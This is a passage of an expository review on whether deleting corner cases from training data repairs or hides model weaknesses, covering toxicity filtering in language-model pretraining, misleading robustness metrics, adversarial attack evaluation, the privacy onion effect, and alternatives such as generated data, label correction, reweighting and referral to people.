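Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, also found a disadvantage of training only on safe text. They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of web text, taught them all to refuse harmful requests, and then fine-tuned them on harmless maths problems, which tends to weaken refusals. After this, the model pretrained on unfiltered text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, compared with 43.8% for the model pretrained only on the safest text. Adding versions of moderately unsafe text that had been rewritten to explain the risks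 lowered that figure to 33.6%.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, an overlapping group of researchers (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) found that models pretrained only on safe text were the least safe of those compared when generating text in the ordinary way, before any fine-tuning. This is only a partial replication, because the other models had trained on rewritten text and examples of refusals instead of the original toxic text. The benefit could have come from those additions and not from exposure to toxic language.

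Filtering has worked better for removing knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained on data filtered of text related to biological threats lacked the unwanted knowledge, and that this safeguard withstood later tampering. The researchers speculate, plausibly, that exposure to harmful text helps only with tendencies, such as toxicity, that require no precise knowledge. A model may be able to write an insult after seeing very few, but it is much less likely to work out detailed scientific facts it has never seen.

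*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a similar experiment with medical text. Removing only the medical words and word parts made it easier to train the model to refuse medical questions, whereas removing whole documents made it harder. The researchers argue that a model can learn to refuse a subject by distinguishing unfamiliar words from familiar ones. That distinction is less useful for toxicity, because toxic text often consists of words that also appear in harmless training text. Whole-document filtering may have worked less well for a similar reason, if medical words remained in documents about other subjects.

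### Comparison with image classifiers

The toxicity experiments resemble the deletion of the barred 7s, since the model is later given a kind of input that was absent, or nearly absent, from its training data. But toxic text is not always rare. The strictest toxicity filter that Longpre and colleagues used removed 39% of C4, and the proportion of 4chan text that worked best for steering was 10% of the training data, which is also a large share. These experiments therefore test the effect of withholding a kind of input from training, whether or not that input is rare.

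Studies that filter toxic text from pretraining data do not test the removal of mislabelled examples. In pretraining, the "label" is the next word in the document, and an insult is an accurate example of how some people write. The theorems about wrong labels therefore give no reason to expect that removing toxic text would make a model harder to fool.

Developers also want different things from classifiers and language models. A digit classifier should recognise a barred 7, and losing that ability has no value in itself. A language model should usually recognise insults but not write them, so removing insults from its training data can help directly, even if it makes the model worse at recognising them.

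Text in a minority dialect is more like a rare group of images, because it is legitimate but uncommon. Dodge and colleagues expect models to perform poorly on such text if developers remove it from the training data. The experiments on rare images make this plausible. However, the audits counted removed text and did not compare models trained with and without it, so they do not show how much worse the models would perform.

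## How to tell a repaired weakness from a hidden one

Suppose a developer deletes corner cases from a training set, retrains the model and gets a higher robustness score. The developer has repaired a weakness if the model now does better on the inputs it used to fail on, and has hidden it if only the score has improved. A single removal can do both if the model becomes more robust on typical inputs but does worse on rare ones, and a good overall score hides the decline.

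### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. A test set has 1,000 inputs, 950 typical and 50 rare. The table shows a model's accuracy before and after a developer removes corner cases from its training data.

| | Typical inputs | Rare inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy before | 50% | 10% | 48.0% |
| Robust accuracy after | 56% | 2% | 53.3% |
| Clean accuracy before | 95% | 60% | 93.25% |
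| Clean accuracy after | 96% | 20% | 92.2% |

Typical inputs make up 95% of the test set, so their 6-point gain adds 5.7 points to overall robust accuracy. The 8-point loss on rare inputs subtracts only 0.4 points. Even if the attack succeeded on every rare input, overall robust accuracy would still be 53.2%.

Errors on unaltered rare inputs double from 20 to 40, but overall clean accuracy falls by only about one point. The model does improve on typical inputs, 57 more of which withstand the attack, but it does worse on rare inputs both with and without the attack.

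### Averages dominated by easy inputs

An average radius can hide even more than an average accuracy, because a few very large radii can outweigh many small ones. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, studied this problem in a certification method that classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. If a share p of the copies gets that answer, and p is at least one half, the certified radius is

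R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Researchers often average R over the test set, counting each wrong answer as zero.

With σ = 1, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy input increases its radius from about 2.3 to 3.0. Raising p from 0 to 0.76 on a hard input adds about the same amount to the average, although it turns a wrong answer into a right one. In an extreme case with two equally common classes and 200 noisy copies of each input, a classifier that always gives the same answer has a higher average radius (0.913) than one that is right on 90% of the copies of every input (0.909).

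Sun and colleagues also tested removal by training a network on noisy CIFAR-10 images, discarding those with a low p partway through, and training on the rest without changing the total number of training steps. The table shows the results for σ = 1. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated size.

| | All images kept | Hard images discarded |
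|---|---|---|
| Average certified radius | 0.534 | 0.665 |
| Accuracy with no alteration | 51.5% | 46.8% |
| Certified accuracy, size 0.25 | 44.1% | 42.1% |
| Certified accuracy, size 0.5 | 36.5% | 37.6% |
| Certified accuracy, size 1 | 23.8% | 28.7% |
| Certified accuracy, size 2 | 6.0% | 12.6% |

The average radius rose by 25% even though the network classified fewer images correctly. The gain against large alterations is real, but the average alone does not show the loss against small ones.

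Removal did not always have this drawback. With σ = 0.25, the average radius rose from 0.486 to 0.515 and accuracy barely changed. With σ = 0.5, the radius also rose, and accuracy after removal was 68.4%. The paper gives two baselines for that setting, 65.7% and 68.7%, so it is unclear whether accuracy improved.

The average radius has influenced much of the research on this method. Sun and colleagues found ten papers from 2020 to 2024 that customised a model and claimed the best results so far. Seven based the claim on the average radius alone, without improving results at every size of alteration.

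### Radii of correctly classified inputs

The average robustness radius over correctly classified inputs can rise even if no individual radius has increased. Hard inputs that a model still gets right tend to lie close to the decision boundary and have small radii. If removing corner cases from the training data makes the model misclassify these inputs, they drop out of the average.

Suppose four test inputs have radii of 4, 4, 4 and 1, and after corner cases are removed from the training data, the model misclassifies the last input but nothing else changes. The average radius over correctly classified inputs rises from 3.25 to 4. If the misclassified input counts as zero, the average over all four falls to 3. Under DeepFool's definition, the misclassified input's radius is its distance to the edge of the wrong region, so if that distance is 2, the average is 3.5.

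The "maximum safe radius" in AIST's *Technical Report on Machine Learning Quality Evaluation and Improvement* (2024) has the same drawback as DeepFool's measure. It does not depend on whether the model's answer is right. One of the report's experiments measures how much the probability of the correct label changes when a digit is altered. If that probability is 0.01 both before and after, the digit counts as perfectly stable, even though the network gets it wrong both times.

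*AI robustness analysis with consideration of corner cases* reports a larger robustness radius after corner cases were removed from the training data. An increase is more convincing if it still appears when the networks trained with and without those cases are tested on the same inputs and every misclassified input is given a radius of zero.

### Filtering the test set

A developer may apply the same filter to the training and test sets, perhaps because the deleted inputs look like errors. In the invented example, this would leave only the 950 typical test inputs. Robust accuracy would rise from 50% to 56% and clean accuracy from 95% to 96%, so the removal would appear harmless.

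Comparing the old model on the full test set with the new one on the filtered set would be even worse. Clean accuracy would seem to rise from 93.25% to 96%, but the old model would have scored 95% on the filtered set, so most of the apparent gain comes from filtering the test set, not from retraining.

In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) measured how much pruning a test can change a model's score. They tested 36 language models on multiple-choice benchmarks and deleted questions that were very similar to others. This thins out the most heavily represented questions, the reverse of removing corner cases. Accuracy changed little on BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions, but often shifted by a statistically significant amount on PubMedQA, which covers biomedical research. The models were the same before and after pruning, so the shifts came from the choice of questions.

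The researchers link this difference to how evenly a model performs across the subject areas of a benchmark. They divide the questions into k groups and calculate a score called harmony:

H = −Σ p(i) · ln p(i) / ln k, where p(i) is proportional to w(i) · exp(−((a(i) − μ) / b)²).

Here w(i) is the share of questions in group i, a(i) is the model's accuracy on that group, μ is its overall accuracy, and b is a scale based on how much the group accuracies vary. The values p(i) add up to 1. Harmony is close to 1 when many groups of similar size have accuracies near the average, and close to 0 when one group dominates.

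Uzunoğlu and colleagues deleted more questions from benchmarks with low harmony, which alone could have caused larger shifts there. However, they found the same pattern when they deleted an equal share of questions from every benchmark, at five levels from 10% to 50%.

Harmony is a useful warning sign but cannot replace results for each group. If a model gets 90% of one half of a benchmark right and 10% of the other half, both halves are equally far from the average, so harmony is 1, the highest possible value.

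Results for small groups can also mislead. On a set of college physics questions, the language model Qwen3-14B scored 69.6% overall and the smaller Qwen3-4B scored 58.8%. On special relativity, the smaller model scored higher, 71.4% to 57.1%. Those percentages could come from as few as seven questions, in which case the smaller model got just one more right.

### Attacks that miss the weakness

A change in training can make one attack less effective even though equally small alterations to the input still fool the model. Robust accuracy measured with that attack then rises, but a different attack can still succeed.

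*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) introduced GAIRAT, a method that gives boundary examples more weight in adversarial training. Like deletion, this changes how much unusual examples count, and the method's developers reported a gain in robustness. Hitaj, Masi and colleagues tested that gain on CIFAR-10 with a modified attack in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021).

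PGD follows the slope of the loss, which depends on the probabilities that a network computes from its class scores. Hitaj and colleagues multiplied the scores by 10 before computing the probabilities. With two classes, this changes scores of 0.3 and 0.1, which give probabilities of 55% and 45%, to 3 and 1, which give 88% and 12%. The highest score stays the highest, so the network's answers do not change, but the attack may get a more useful slope.

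| Training method | Robust accuracy, ordinary PGD | Robust accuracy, scores multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 46.73% | 52.61% |
| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 43.89% |

The modified attack was stronger against GAIRAT but weaker against ordinary adversarial training. A fair comparison uses the more damaging attack for each network, which gives 46.73% for ordinary adversarial training and 43.89% for GAIRAT. GAIRAT then trails by almost 3 points instead of leading by 7.

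Running ordinary PGD for 200 steps instead of 20 barely lowered GAIRAT's score, so a developer who only ran the same attack for longer would probably have missed the problem. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) also reports that GAIRAT and another reweighting method, MAIL, tend to lose robust accuracy as the multiplier grows. It suggests that researchers had designed such methods to do well against PGD because the stronger AutoAttack was still fairly new.

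An attack can also be too weak because it ignores part of the defence. Liu, Chen and Chen, for example, used a cleaned network to help detect attacks, but each attack targeted only one of the detector's two networks. Outlier filters are also an unreliable defence against deliberately corrupted training data.

### Missing comparisons with random removal

Deleting corner cases also makes the training set smaller. If the number of training steps stays the same, the network trains on each remaining example more often. Either change could affect robustness, no matter which examples the developer deletes. The developer can measure these effects by training another network with the same number of randomly chosen examples deleted instead.

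An MNIST experiment in the AIST report shows why this comparison matters. The researchers scored each of the 60,000 training digits by its neuron coverage, the share of neurons in one layer that it activates. They ranked the digits by this score and trained networks on five overlapping sets of 40,000, from the lowest scores to the highest. They then tested the networks on digits altered with noise, missing patches, added frames, rotation and changes of size. The middle set, which left out the digits with the lowest and highest coverage, generally gave the most stable results. Stability differed by about 10% between the sets.

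The researchers did not train a network on 40,000 random digits. Each of the other four sets left out more digits from one end of the ranking than from the other, which may have made its network unusually unstable. The middle set might therefore be no better than a random one. The researchers also did not test an adversarial attack, so the experiment does not show whether removing digits made the network harder to fool on purpose.

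According to the report's summary, removal increased robustness without reducing correctness. Accuracy was similar across the five sets, at about 96%, but a network trained on all 60,000 digits reached 99%. Training a network on 40,000 randomly chosen digits would have shown how much of the gap came from having fewer digits.

Dong, Liu and Shang did include random removal in their work on adversarial training, which makes their finding about the hardest images more convincing.

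### The privacy onion effect

Removing the most vulnerable examples can make others vulnerable. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) found this in *The Privacy Onion Effect* for membership inference, a privacy attack that tries to determine whether a particular example was in a model's training set. The attack relies on models responding differently to examples they were trained on.

The researchers trained 200,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 to measure how exposed each of the 50,000 training images was. They set the attack to misidentify only 0.01% of images outside the training set as belonging to it.

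| Images attacked | Training images correctly identified |
|---|---|
| All 50,000, before removal | 1.5% |
| The 45,000 least exposed, before removal | 0.1% |
| The same 45,000, after deleting the other 5,000 and retraining | 0.6% |

Deleting the 5,000 most exposed images reduced the attack's success rate by a factor of 2.5. The rate would have fallen by a factor of 15 if the deletion had not affected the other images, but some that had been safe became exposed. Carlini and colleagues compare this to peeling an onion, since removing one layer of outliers reveals another.

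Deleting 5,000 random images left the attack about as successful as before, so the smaller training set does not explain the effect. Measurement error does not explain it either, because two separate sets of 100,000 networks agreed on 4,974 of the 5,000 most exposed images. Deleting 100 images at a time and remeasuring exposure after each round gave almost the same result as deleting all 5,000 at once.

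The effect seems to depend on similar images. For each of ten images that had become much more exposed, the researchers deleted only the 25 training images that had protected it most. This produced more than half of the increase in exposure that deleting all 5,000 had caused. An unusual image may become easy to single out once a few similar but stranger images are removed from the training set.

Carlini and colleagues measured privacy, not robustness, so it is unclear how far their result applies to robustness. The AIST report argues that membership inference can be seen as a test of robustness because it exploits a model's poor performance far from its training examples. That argument is plausible, but a privacy attack does not alter the input or measure the input's distance from the decision boundary.

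Carlini and colleagues also offer an analogy that suggests how privacy and robustness might differ. A support vector machine is a classifier whose boundary depends only on the training examples closest to it. If a developer deletes those examples and retrains, other examples become the closest, and information about them can leak instead. But if a straight boundary separates the classes perfectly, deleting examples never narrows the gap between the boundary and the nearest remaining example, and often widens it. Deleting the barred 7s, for instance, widened it from 1 to 4. An attack may then need to alter the new closest examples more than it had to alter the old ones.

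The part of the onion effect most likely to carry over is that an example is an outlier only relative to the rest of the training set. A developer who deletes the highest-scoring examples and rescores the rest will probably find new outliers, and could repeat this indefinitely. Each round could delete more of the useful rare examples, which Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) describe in *SoK* as statistically indistinguishable from mislabelled ones during training.

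### A test that would separate repair from hiding

To find out whether removal has repaired a weakness, a developer should set aside a test set before scoring any examples and never filter it. People should check the test labels, because a correct reading of a mislabelled digit would otherwise count as an error. The developer should also define the groups of interest in advance, such as 7s with a crossbar or collapsed lungs without a chest drain, so that the results cannot influence the choice.

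Each rare group needs enough test inputs to distinguish a real change from chance. In the invented example, robust accuracy on rare inputs falls from 10% to 2%, but with only 50 such inputs, that is a drop from five correct to one, which could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 rare inputs, the drop would be from 100 to 20, which is much less likely to be due to chance. A random sample may contain very few rare inputs, and Poretschkin and colleagues ask developers to document their efforts to search for them. Developers should report results for these extra inputs separately from the overall score, or weight them by how common such inputs are in use.

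If the developer plans to delete 5,000 of 50,000 training examples, the test should compare at least four kinds of model:

- one trained on all 50,000 examples
- one trained without the 5,000 suspected corner cases
- one trained without 5,000 random examples
- one trained without 5,000 random examples, with the same number taken from each class as in the corner-case removal.

The last comparison shows whether a gain came from deleting those particular examples or from changing the balance between classes, which seems to explain some of the gain that Lee and colleagues reported. All the models should have the same design and number of training steps. The developer should use separate validation data to choose other settings, such as when to stop training.

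The developer should then test each model with several attacks, including one designed for its defence. An input should count as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them. For each group, the developer should report clean accuracy, and robust accuracy at several attack sizes. Any average radius should cover the same inputs for every model and count misclassified inputs as zero.

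Networks trained in the same way can give different answers, so each comparison also needs several training runs. Vysogorets and colleagues averaged their pruning results over three runs. More may be needed when the expected gain is only half a percentage point, or when a rare group has few test inputs.

Repeated runs also prevent developers from mistaking chance for repair. A developer might count how many of the original network's errors the new network gets right, but some of those errors will have happened by chance. If networks trained on the full data misclassify a certain input half the time, a new network has an even chance of getting it right, even if removing the corner cases did nothing.

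The developer should therefore use one set of networks trained on all the data to find the difficult inputs, then train new networks both with and without the suspected corner cases. Suppose the new networks trained on all the data get 30% of the difficult inputs right, and those trained without the corner cases get 35%. Removal has then repaired at most 5% of these weaknesses, because retraining on all the data already fixes the other 30%. If networks trained with random examples removed instead also reach 35%, removing the corner cases in particular has repaired none.

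## Adding, relabelling or reweighting corner cases instead

Instead of deleting correctly labelled corner cases from a training set, a developer can add more like them or give them more weight in training. If the labels are wrong, the developer can correct them. Some inputs will still be too unusual for any of this to help, and the system can pass those to a person.

### Generating corner cases and retraining on them

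Software engineers test programs by generating inputs that make them fail. *DeepXplore* (2017) describes an early tool that does this for neural networks by looking for inputs on which several networks built for the same task disagree. The tool also tries to activate as many neurons as possible, on the theory that this tests more of what the networks have learned. The researchers added 100 of these inputs to the 60,000 MNIST training digits and retrained three networks. Accuracy improved by 1–3% more than when they added the same number of random or adversarial inputs. They labelled the new digits by a majority vote of the networks, which saves work but adds a wrong label whenever most of the networks make the same mistake.

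*DeepTest* (2017) reports a similar experiment with a network that steers a car. The researchers added artificial fog and rain to recorded images, retrained the network on the original training data plus 66% of the altered images, and tested it on the other 34%. Its mean squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain, but only from 0.10 to 0.09 on unaltered images. The test images had the same artificial effects as the training images, so the gains may not carry over to real weather. *DeepRoad* (2018) calls these effects unrealistic and points out that DeepTest simulated rain by drawing lines over the image.

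Later studies found little connection between how many neurons a test activates and how much retraining on it improves robustness. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *RobOT*, therefore chose test cases by their loss. Their tool alters an image within a small distance ε and computes

ε · ‖∇L(x)‖,

where ∇L(x) is the slope of the loss at the altered image x. A value near zero suggests that the loss has levelled off near its peak, so few other alterations of that size would do more damage. The tool keeps images with high values as well as low ones, so that the network trains on both weak and strong attacks. In 20 minutes it generated fewer cases than a tool based on neuron activation (13,667 compared with 17,864, averaged over four datasets), but retraining on them improved robustness by 51.1% instead of 34.2%.

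The improvement depended on which tools generated the test cases. When Wang and colleagues retrained networks on cases from standard adversarial attacks and tested them on cases from three other tools, robustness was 19% to 26% lower on average. On CIFAR-10, even networks retrained using their best selection method classified only 18% to 25% of those cases correctly.

An industry example has the same limitation. AI Singapore's *Robustness Testing of AI Systems* describes a model that classifies a person's activity from the positions of points on the body. Engineers tested the model with a tool that mirrored its inputs from left to right, then retrained the model on additional, altered data.

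| Model | Accuracy on the ordinary test set | Defects found in 5,000 iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.3% | 2,193 |
| Retrained | 64.3% | 94 |

The number of defects fell by 96%, and accuracy fell by one percentage point. The engineers added data and removed none, so this is not evidence for cleaning. AI Singapore says the result gives more confidence that the model will handle unseen inputs, but the test supports that conclusion only for mirrored poses, the one kind of alteration it covered. The improvement may also be smaller than the drop in defects implies, because the tool puts each input that the model gets wrong back in the queue for further alteration, so one weakness can produce many defects.

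Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested how far such retraining carries over. They laid semi-transparent geometric patterns over half of the training images and retrained an image classifier. The retrained classifier coped with patterns of new shapes, sizes and rotations, but not patterns in new colours.

Nobody can generate every corner case in advance. If a road scene varies in ten ways, such as weather and lighting, and each of these has five settings, there are about 9.8 million combinations. Even a dataset with an image of each would contain only conditions that someone had thought of. Generating cases is therefore most useful for known weaknesses. To find out whether retraining has taught the model anything more general, developers need to test it on a kind of case they left out.

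### Why robust training needs more data

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) prove that learning to resist attacks can take far more examples than learning to classify unaltered inputs. In their model, each input is a list of d numbers, made by adding random noise to the class average, which is θ for one class and −θ for the other. Each entry of θ is about 1 in size, and the noise in each number has a standard deviation of up to about d^(1/4).

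A single example is enough to classify unaltered inputs with at most 1% error. The noise in that example is larger than the signal in each entry, but it mostly cancels out over all d entries. An attacker who may change every entry by ε can prevent this cancellation by making each change in the direction that does the most harm. The classifier must then average enough examples to reduce the noise in each entry, and the number it needs is roughly

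n ≈ ε² · √d,

up to constants and a factor of log d. For a fixed attack size, going from 10,000 to 1,000,000 dimensions makes robust learning need about ten times as many examples, while one example remains enough for ordinary accuracy. The lower limit applies to every learning method, so a better algorithm cannot avoid it.

The result depends on the kind of data. In a second model, where every entry is either −1 or 1, a classifier that first rounds each entry to the nearer of the two needs no more examples for robustness than for ordinary accuracy. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, which may be why robustness is much easier to achieve on them than on colour photographs. This is another reason not to generalise from removal experiments on MNIST.

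The extra examples do not all need labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the robust error into a part for wrong answers and a part for answers that change under attack, and the second part can be measured without labels. However, *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) proves that for some simple models, more data can widen the gap between the robust and standard versions' errors on unaltered inputs before eventually narrowing it.

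Large datasets collected from the web seem to help only modestly. Across 36 image models, Zimmerli and colleagues found that attacks succeeded about 3.2 percentage points less often for each tenfold increase in training data. The models with more data also tended to be larger, and the figure fell to 0.46 points once the researchers accounted for model size. The attacks were visible changes such as masks and altered colours, whereas Schmidt and Santurkar's theory concerns tiny worst-case alterations.

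### Training on generated images

Adversarial training has improved much more with images generated by diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into images like those in their training set. The table shows CIFAR-10 results for attacks of 8/255, which Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) collected in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*.

| Generated images | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
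|---|---|---|---|
| None | Wide ResNet, 34 layers | 84.62% | 55.27% |
| 1 million | Wide ResNet, 28 layers | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| 20 million | Wide ResNet, 28 layers | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| 50 million | Vision transformer | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| 50 million, with the new method | Vision transformer | 95.13% | 72.03% |

The new method also trains the classifier to represent attacked images much as the diffusion model does. The classifiers and training times differ too, so the number of images does not explain the whole increase. Even so, clean and robust accuracy both rose, whereas removing the hardest images from CIFAR-10 raised robust accuracy only slightly and lowered clean accuracy. On these figures, a developer who can generate millions of images has little reason to prefer removal.

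Huang and colleagues cite evidence that generated images are easier to classify than real ones. Adding millions of easy images makes hard examples a smaller share of the training set, so it may work partly as removal does, while keeping the hard examples. This explanation is speculative, and the overall accuracies do not show what happened to rare groups.

Adding more images also has a limit. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 300 million generated images, and predicted that accuracy would level off near 90% with further increases in scale. People in a small trial also scored about 90% on the attacked images, because some alterations had changed what the picture seemed to show. Those images were in effect mislabelled, so a classifier should not be expected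 to give the original answer.

### Generating images of rare classes

Useful images are harder to generate for scarce cases. According to *Contrastive Conditional-Unconditional Alignment for Long-tailed Diffusion Model* (2025), when a class has few training images, a standard diffusion model produces near-copies of them. The paper proposes a training method that gives more varied results.

Zhang, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains*, tried to improve a rescue robot's recognition of injuries. They had 362 photographs of actors and mannequins with simulated wounds, and used several generators to expand the training data to 2,000 images per class. No generator consistently did better than AugMix, which distorts and blends copies of the real images. Some generators copied the training images, while others produced impossible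 anatomy. Even the plausible images tended to show clean, well-lit, typical wounds, so they added few of the difficult cases the classifier needed.

Dushenev, Karpov and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Synthetic Data Generation with Diffusion Models for Downstream Vision Tasks*, report better results. They adapted a large diffusion model to about 50 real images of a rare class and added four generated images for every real one. The share of cases that a classifier found rose from 6% to 42% for cracked tiles and from 13% to 74% for a rare disease in chest X-rays.

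The X-ray result is less impressive than it looks, because the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well the classifier ranked diseased images above healthy ones, fell from 0.846 to 0.677. The classifier may mainly have started reporting the disease more often, which a developer could achieve by lowering the threshold. On the tiles the same score rose from 0.141 to 0.313, which suggests a real improvement. Dushenev and colleagues did not compare their images with ordinary distorted copies, over which generated images showed no consistent advantage in the injury study.

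### Correcting labels

Developers usually look for wrong labels by comparing each label with the prediction of a model that did not train on that example. Confident learning, the method behind the audit of test sets mentioned earlier, sets a separate threshold for each class, equal to the average probability the model gives that class over the examples labelled with it. If the average is 0.9 for the digit 1 and the model gives a digit labelled 7 a 0.95 probability of being a 1, the method flags it as a likely 1. Separate thresholds help because a model may be more confident about some classes than others.

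People then check the flagged examples. The audit estimated that at least 0.15% of labels were wrong in the MNIST test set, 0.54% in CIFAR-10, 5.85% in CIFAR-100 and 10.12% in QuickDraw, a collection of quick sketches. On average, the reviewers confirmed only about half of the flagged errors. A developer who deleted every flagged example without review might therefore delete about as many correctly labelled examples as mislabelled ones, and many of the correctly labelled ones could belong to rare groups.

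*DeepXplore* traces wrong labels in another way. It relabelled 30% of the 9s in MNIST as 1s, then trained one network on these labels and another on the originals. It generated digits that the first network classified as 1 and the second as 9, and searched the training set for the most similar images. This found 95.6% of the wrong labels. However, the method requires a network trained on correct labels, which a developer with an unchecked dataset does not have.

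Correcting a label has the clearest advantage over deleting the example when the example is rare. Deleting a mislabelled plain 7 is enough, because the network can learn from the other plain 7s. But if the only barred 7 in the training set is labelled 1, deleting it leaves the network with no barred 7 to learn from, while correcting the label removes the error and keeps the example. Deletion is better for a smudge, which has no right label. For an ambiguous 4, a developer can divide the label between 4 and 9. Difficulty-proportional label smoothing does something similar automatically, but it cannot tell an ambiguous digit from a clear, rare one.

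### Giving more weight to mistakes

*Just Train Twice* (JTT; Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) does the reverse of removal. It first trains a model for a limited time and records which training examples that model gets wrong. It then trains a second model on a set that contains each of those examples many times and every other example once.

The table compares JTT with standard training and with a method that needs a group label for every training example. CivilComments is a set of online comments that a model has to classify as toxic or not.

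| Dataset | Standard: average | Standard: worst group | JTT: average | JTT: worst group | With group labels: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 72.6% | 93.3% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA, hair colour | 95.6% | 47.2% | 88.0% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.4% | 67.9% | 78.6% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 92.6% | 57.4% | 91.1% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

JTT raised worst-group accuracy by 16.2 points on average but lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points. It worked because the first model's mistakes included most of the worst group. On Waterbirds, that group made up 1.2% of the training set but 19.1% of the mistakes. When Liu and colleagues replaced each mistake with a random example from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. The benefit therefore came from giving more weight to certain groups, and the difficulty of the individual images hardly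 mattered.

The method still needs group labels for a small validation set, which developers use to choose settings such as the length of the first training run. When the researchers chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy was 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, both lower than with standard training. The length of the first run matters because a model trained for too long fits the whole training set, leaving no mistakes to reweight. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) also points out this weakness.

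Wrong labels are a more basic problem. If the first model has learned a class well, its predictions will disagree with the wrong labels, so JTT treats those examples as errors and gives them more weight too. Suppose a training set of 10,000 contains 100 examples from a rare group and 100 wrong labels, and JTT counts exactly these 200 as errors. If the second training set repeats each of them 50 times, it has 19,800 entries, 5,000 of them with wrong labels, and the share of wrong labels rises from 1% to about 25%. The second model may then learn wrong answers or, if it is flexible enough to fit every label, become easier to attack. It is therefore better to correct labels before reweighting. Benign adversarial training, which reduces the weight of some atypical examples, has the opposite risk of neglecting a useful rare example that resembles another class.

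### Passing unfamiliar inputs to a person

A system does not have to answer every input. Suppose a wrong answer costs C, passing the input to a person costs R, and the person is always right. If the system's answer has a probability p of being right, answering has an expected cost of (1 − p) · C. The system should pass the input on when

p < 1 − R/C.

If an error is 50 times as bad as a referral, the system should answer only when it is at least 98% likely to be right. This rule requires accurate probabilities, but a model can assign a high probability to a wrong answer when an input is unlike anything in its training data. Developers can add a separate check for unfamiliar inputs, such as the surprise score.

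In the example of 7s and 4s, deleting the barred 7s left a classifier that read every barred 7 as a 4. A barred 7 has a bar of length 6, which is 2 away from the closest remaining training examples, 4s with a length of 8. If the system referred every input more than 1 away from all its training examples, it would refer the barred 7s instead of misreading them. It would also refer a 4 that an attacker had shortened to 6. Removal does less harm in a system with this check, and the deleted examples can still be used to test the check.

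Referring unusual inputs to a person can also fail. A threshold that catches every unusual input may refer too many ordinary ones, and a car in traffic may not have time to wait for an answer. The person can also be wrong, as the remote assistant was when a Waymo car sent a query about a school bus in Austin. The Fraunhofer assessment catalogue by Poretschkin and colleagues has separate sections on robustness, estimating a model's uncertainty, and intercepting its errors.

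### What standards and law ask for

The catalogue's requirement to search for corner cases discourages developers from removing them but does not forbid it. Even if a developer deleted such inputs from the training set, they would still have to show that the system handles them.

AIST's *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* asks developers to identify the situations a system will meet, collect enough data for each, and keep the data representative of how often each occurs in use. These last two aims can conflict. If a hazard appears in one of every 10,000 images, a representative set of 50,000 contains about five examples, probably too few to learn from. Deleting those five would make the shortage worse. The guideline also calls for accurate labels, which supports correcting or deleting wrong ones.

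Unlike the catalogue and the guideline, Article 10 of the EU AI Act is law. It covers high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants, and requires their training data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. It lists cleaning as a step in data preparation, so it permits removal in principle. Deleting wrong labels helps meet the requirement on errors, but deleting a rare group that the system will serve could breach the requirement on representativeness. The Act as adopted in 2024 set start dates of August 2026 for most high-risk systems and August 2027 for AI in certain regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028.

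ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), an international specification for road vehicles, treats dataset preparation as a safety process in which developers set requirements for the data and check that the data meet them. Under that approach, a developer would need to justify removing corner cases. For example, if the requirements include pedestrians at night, the developer could delete a mislabelled image of one but would have to make sure that enough correctly labelled images remained.
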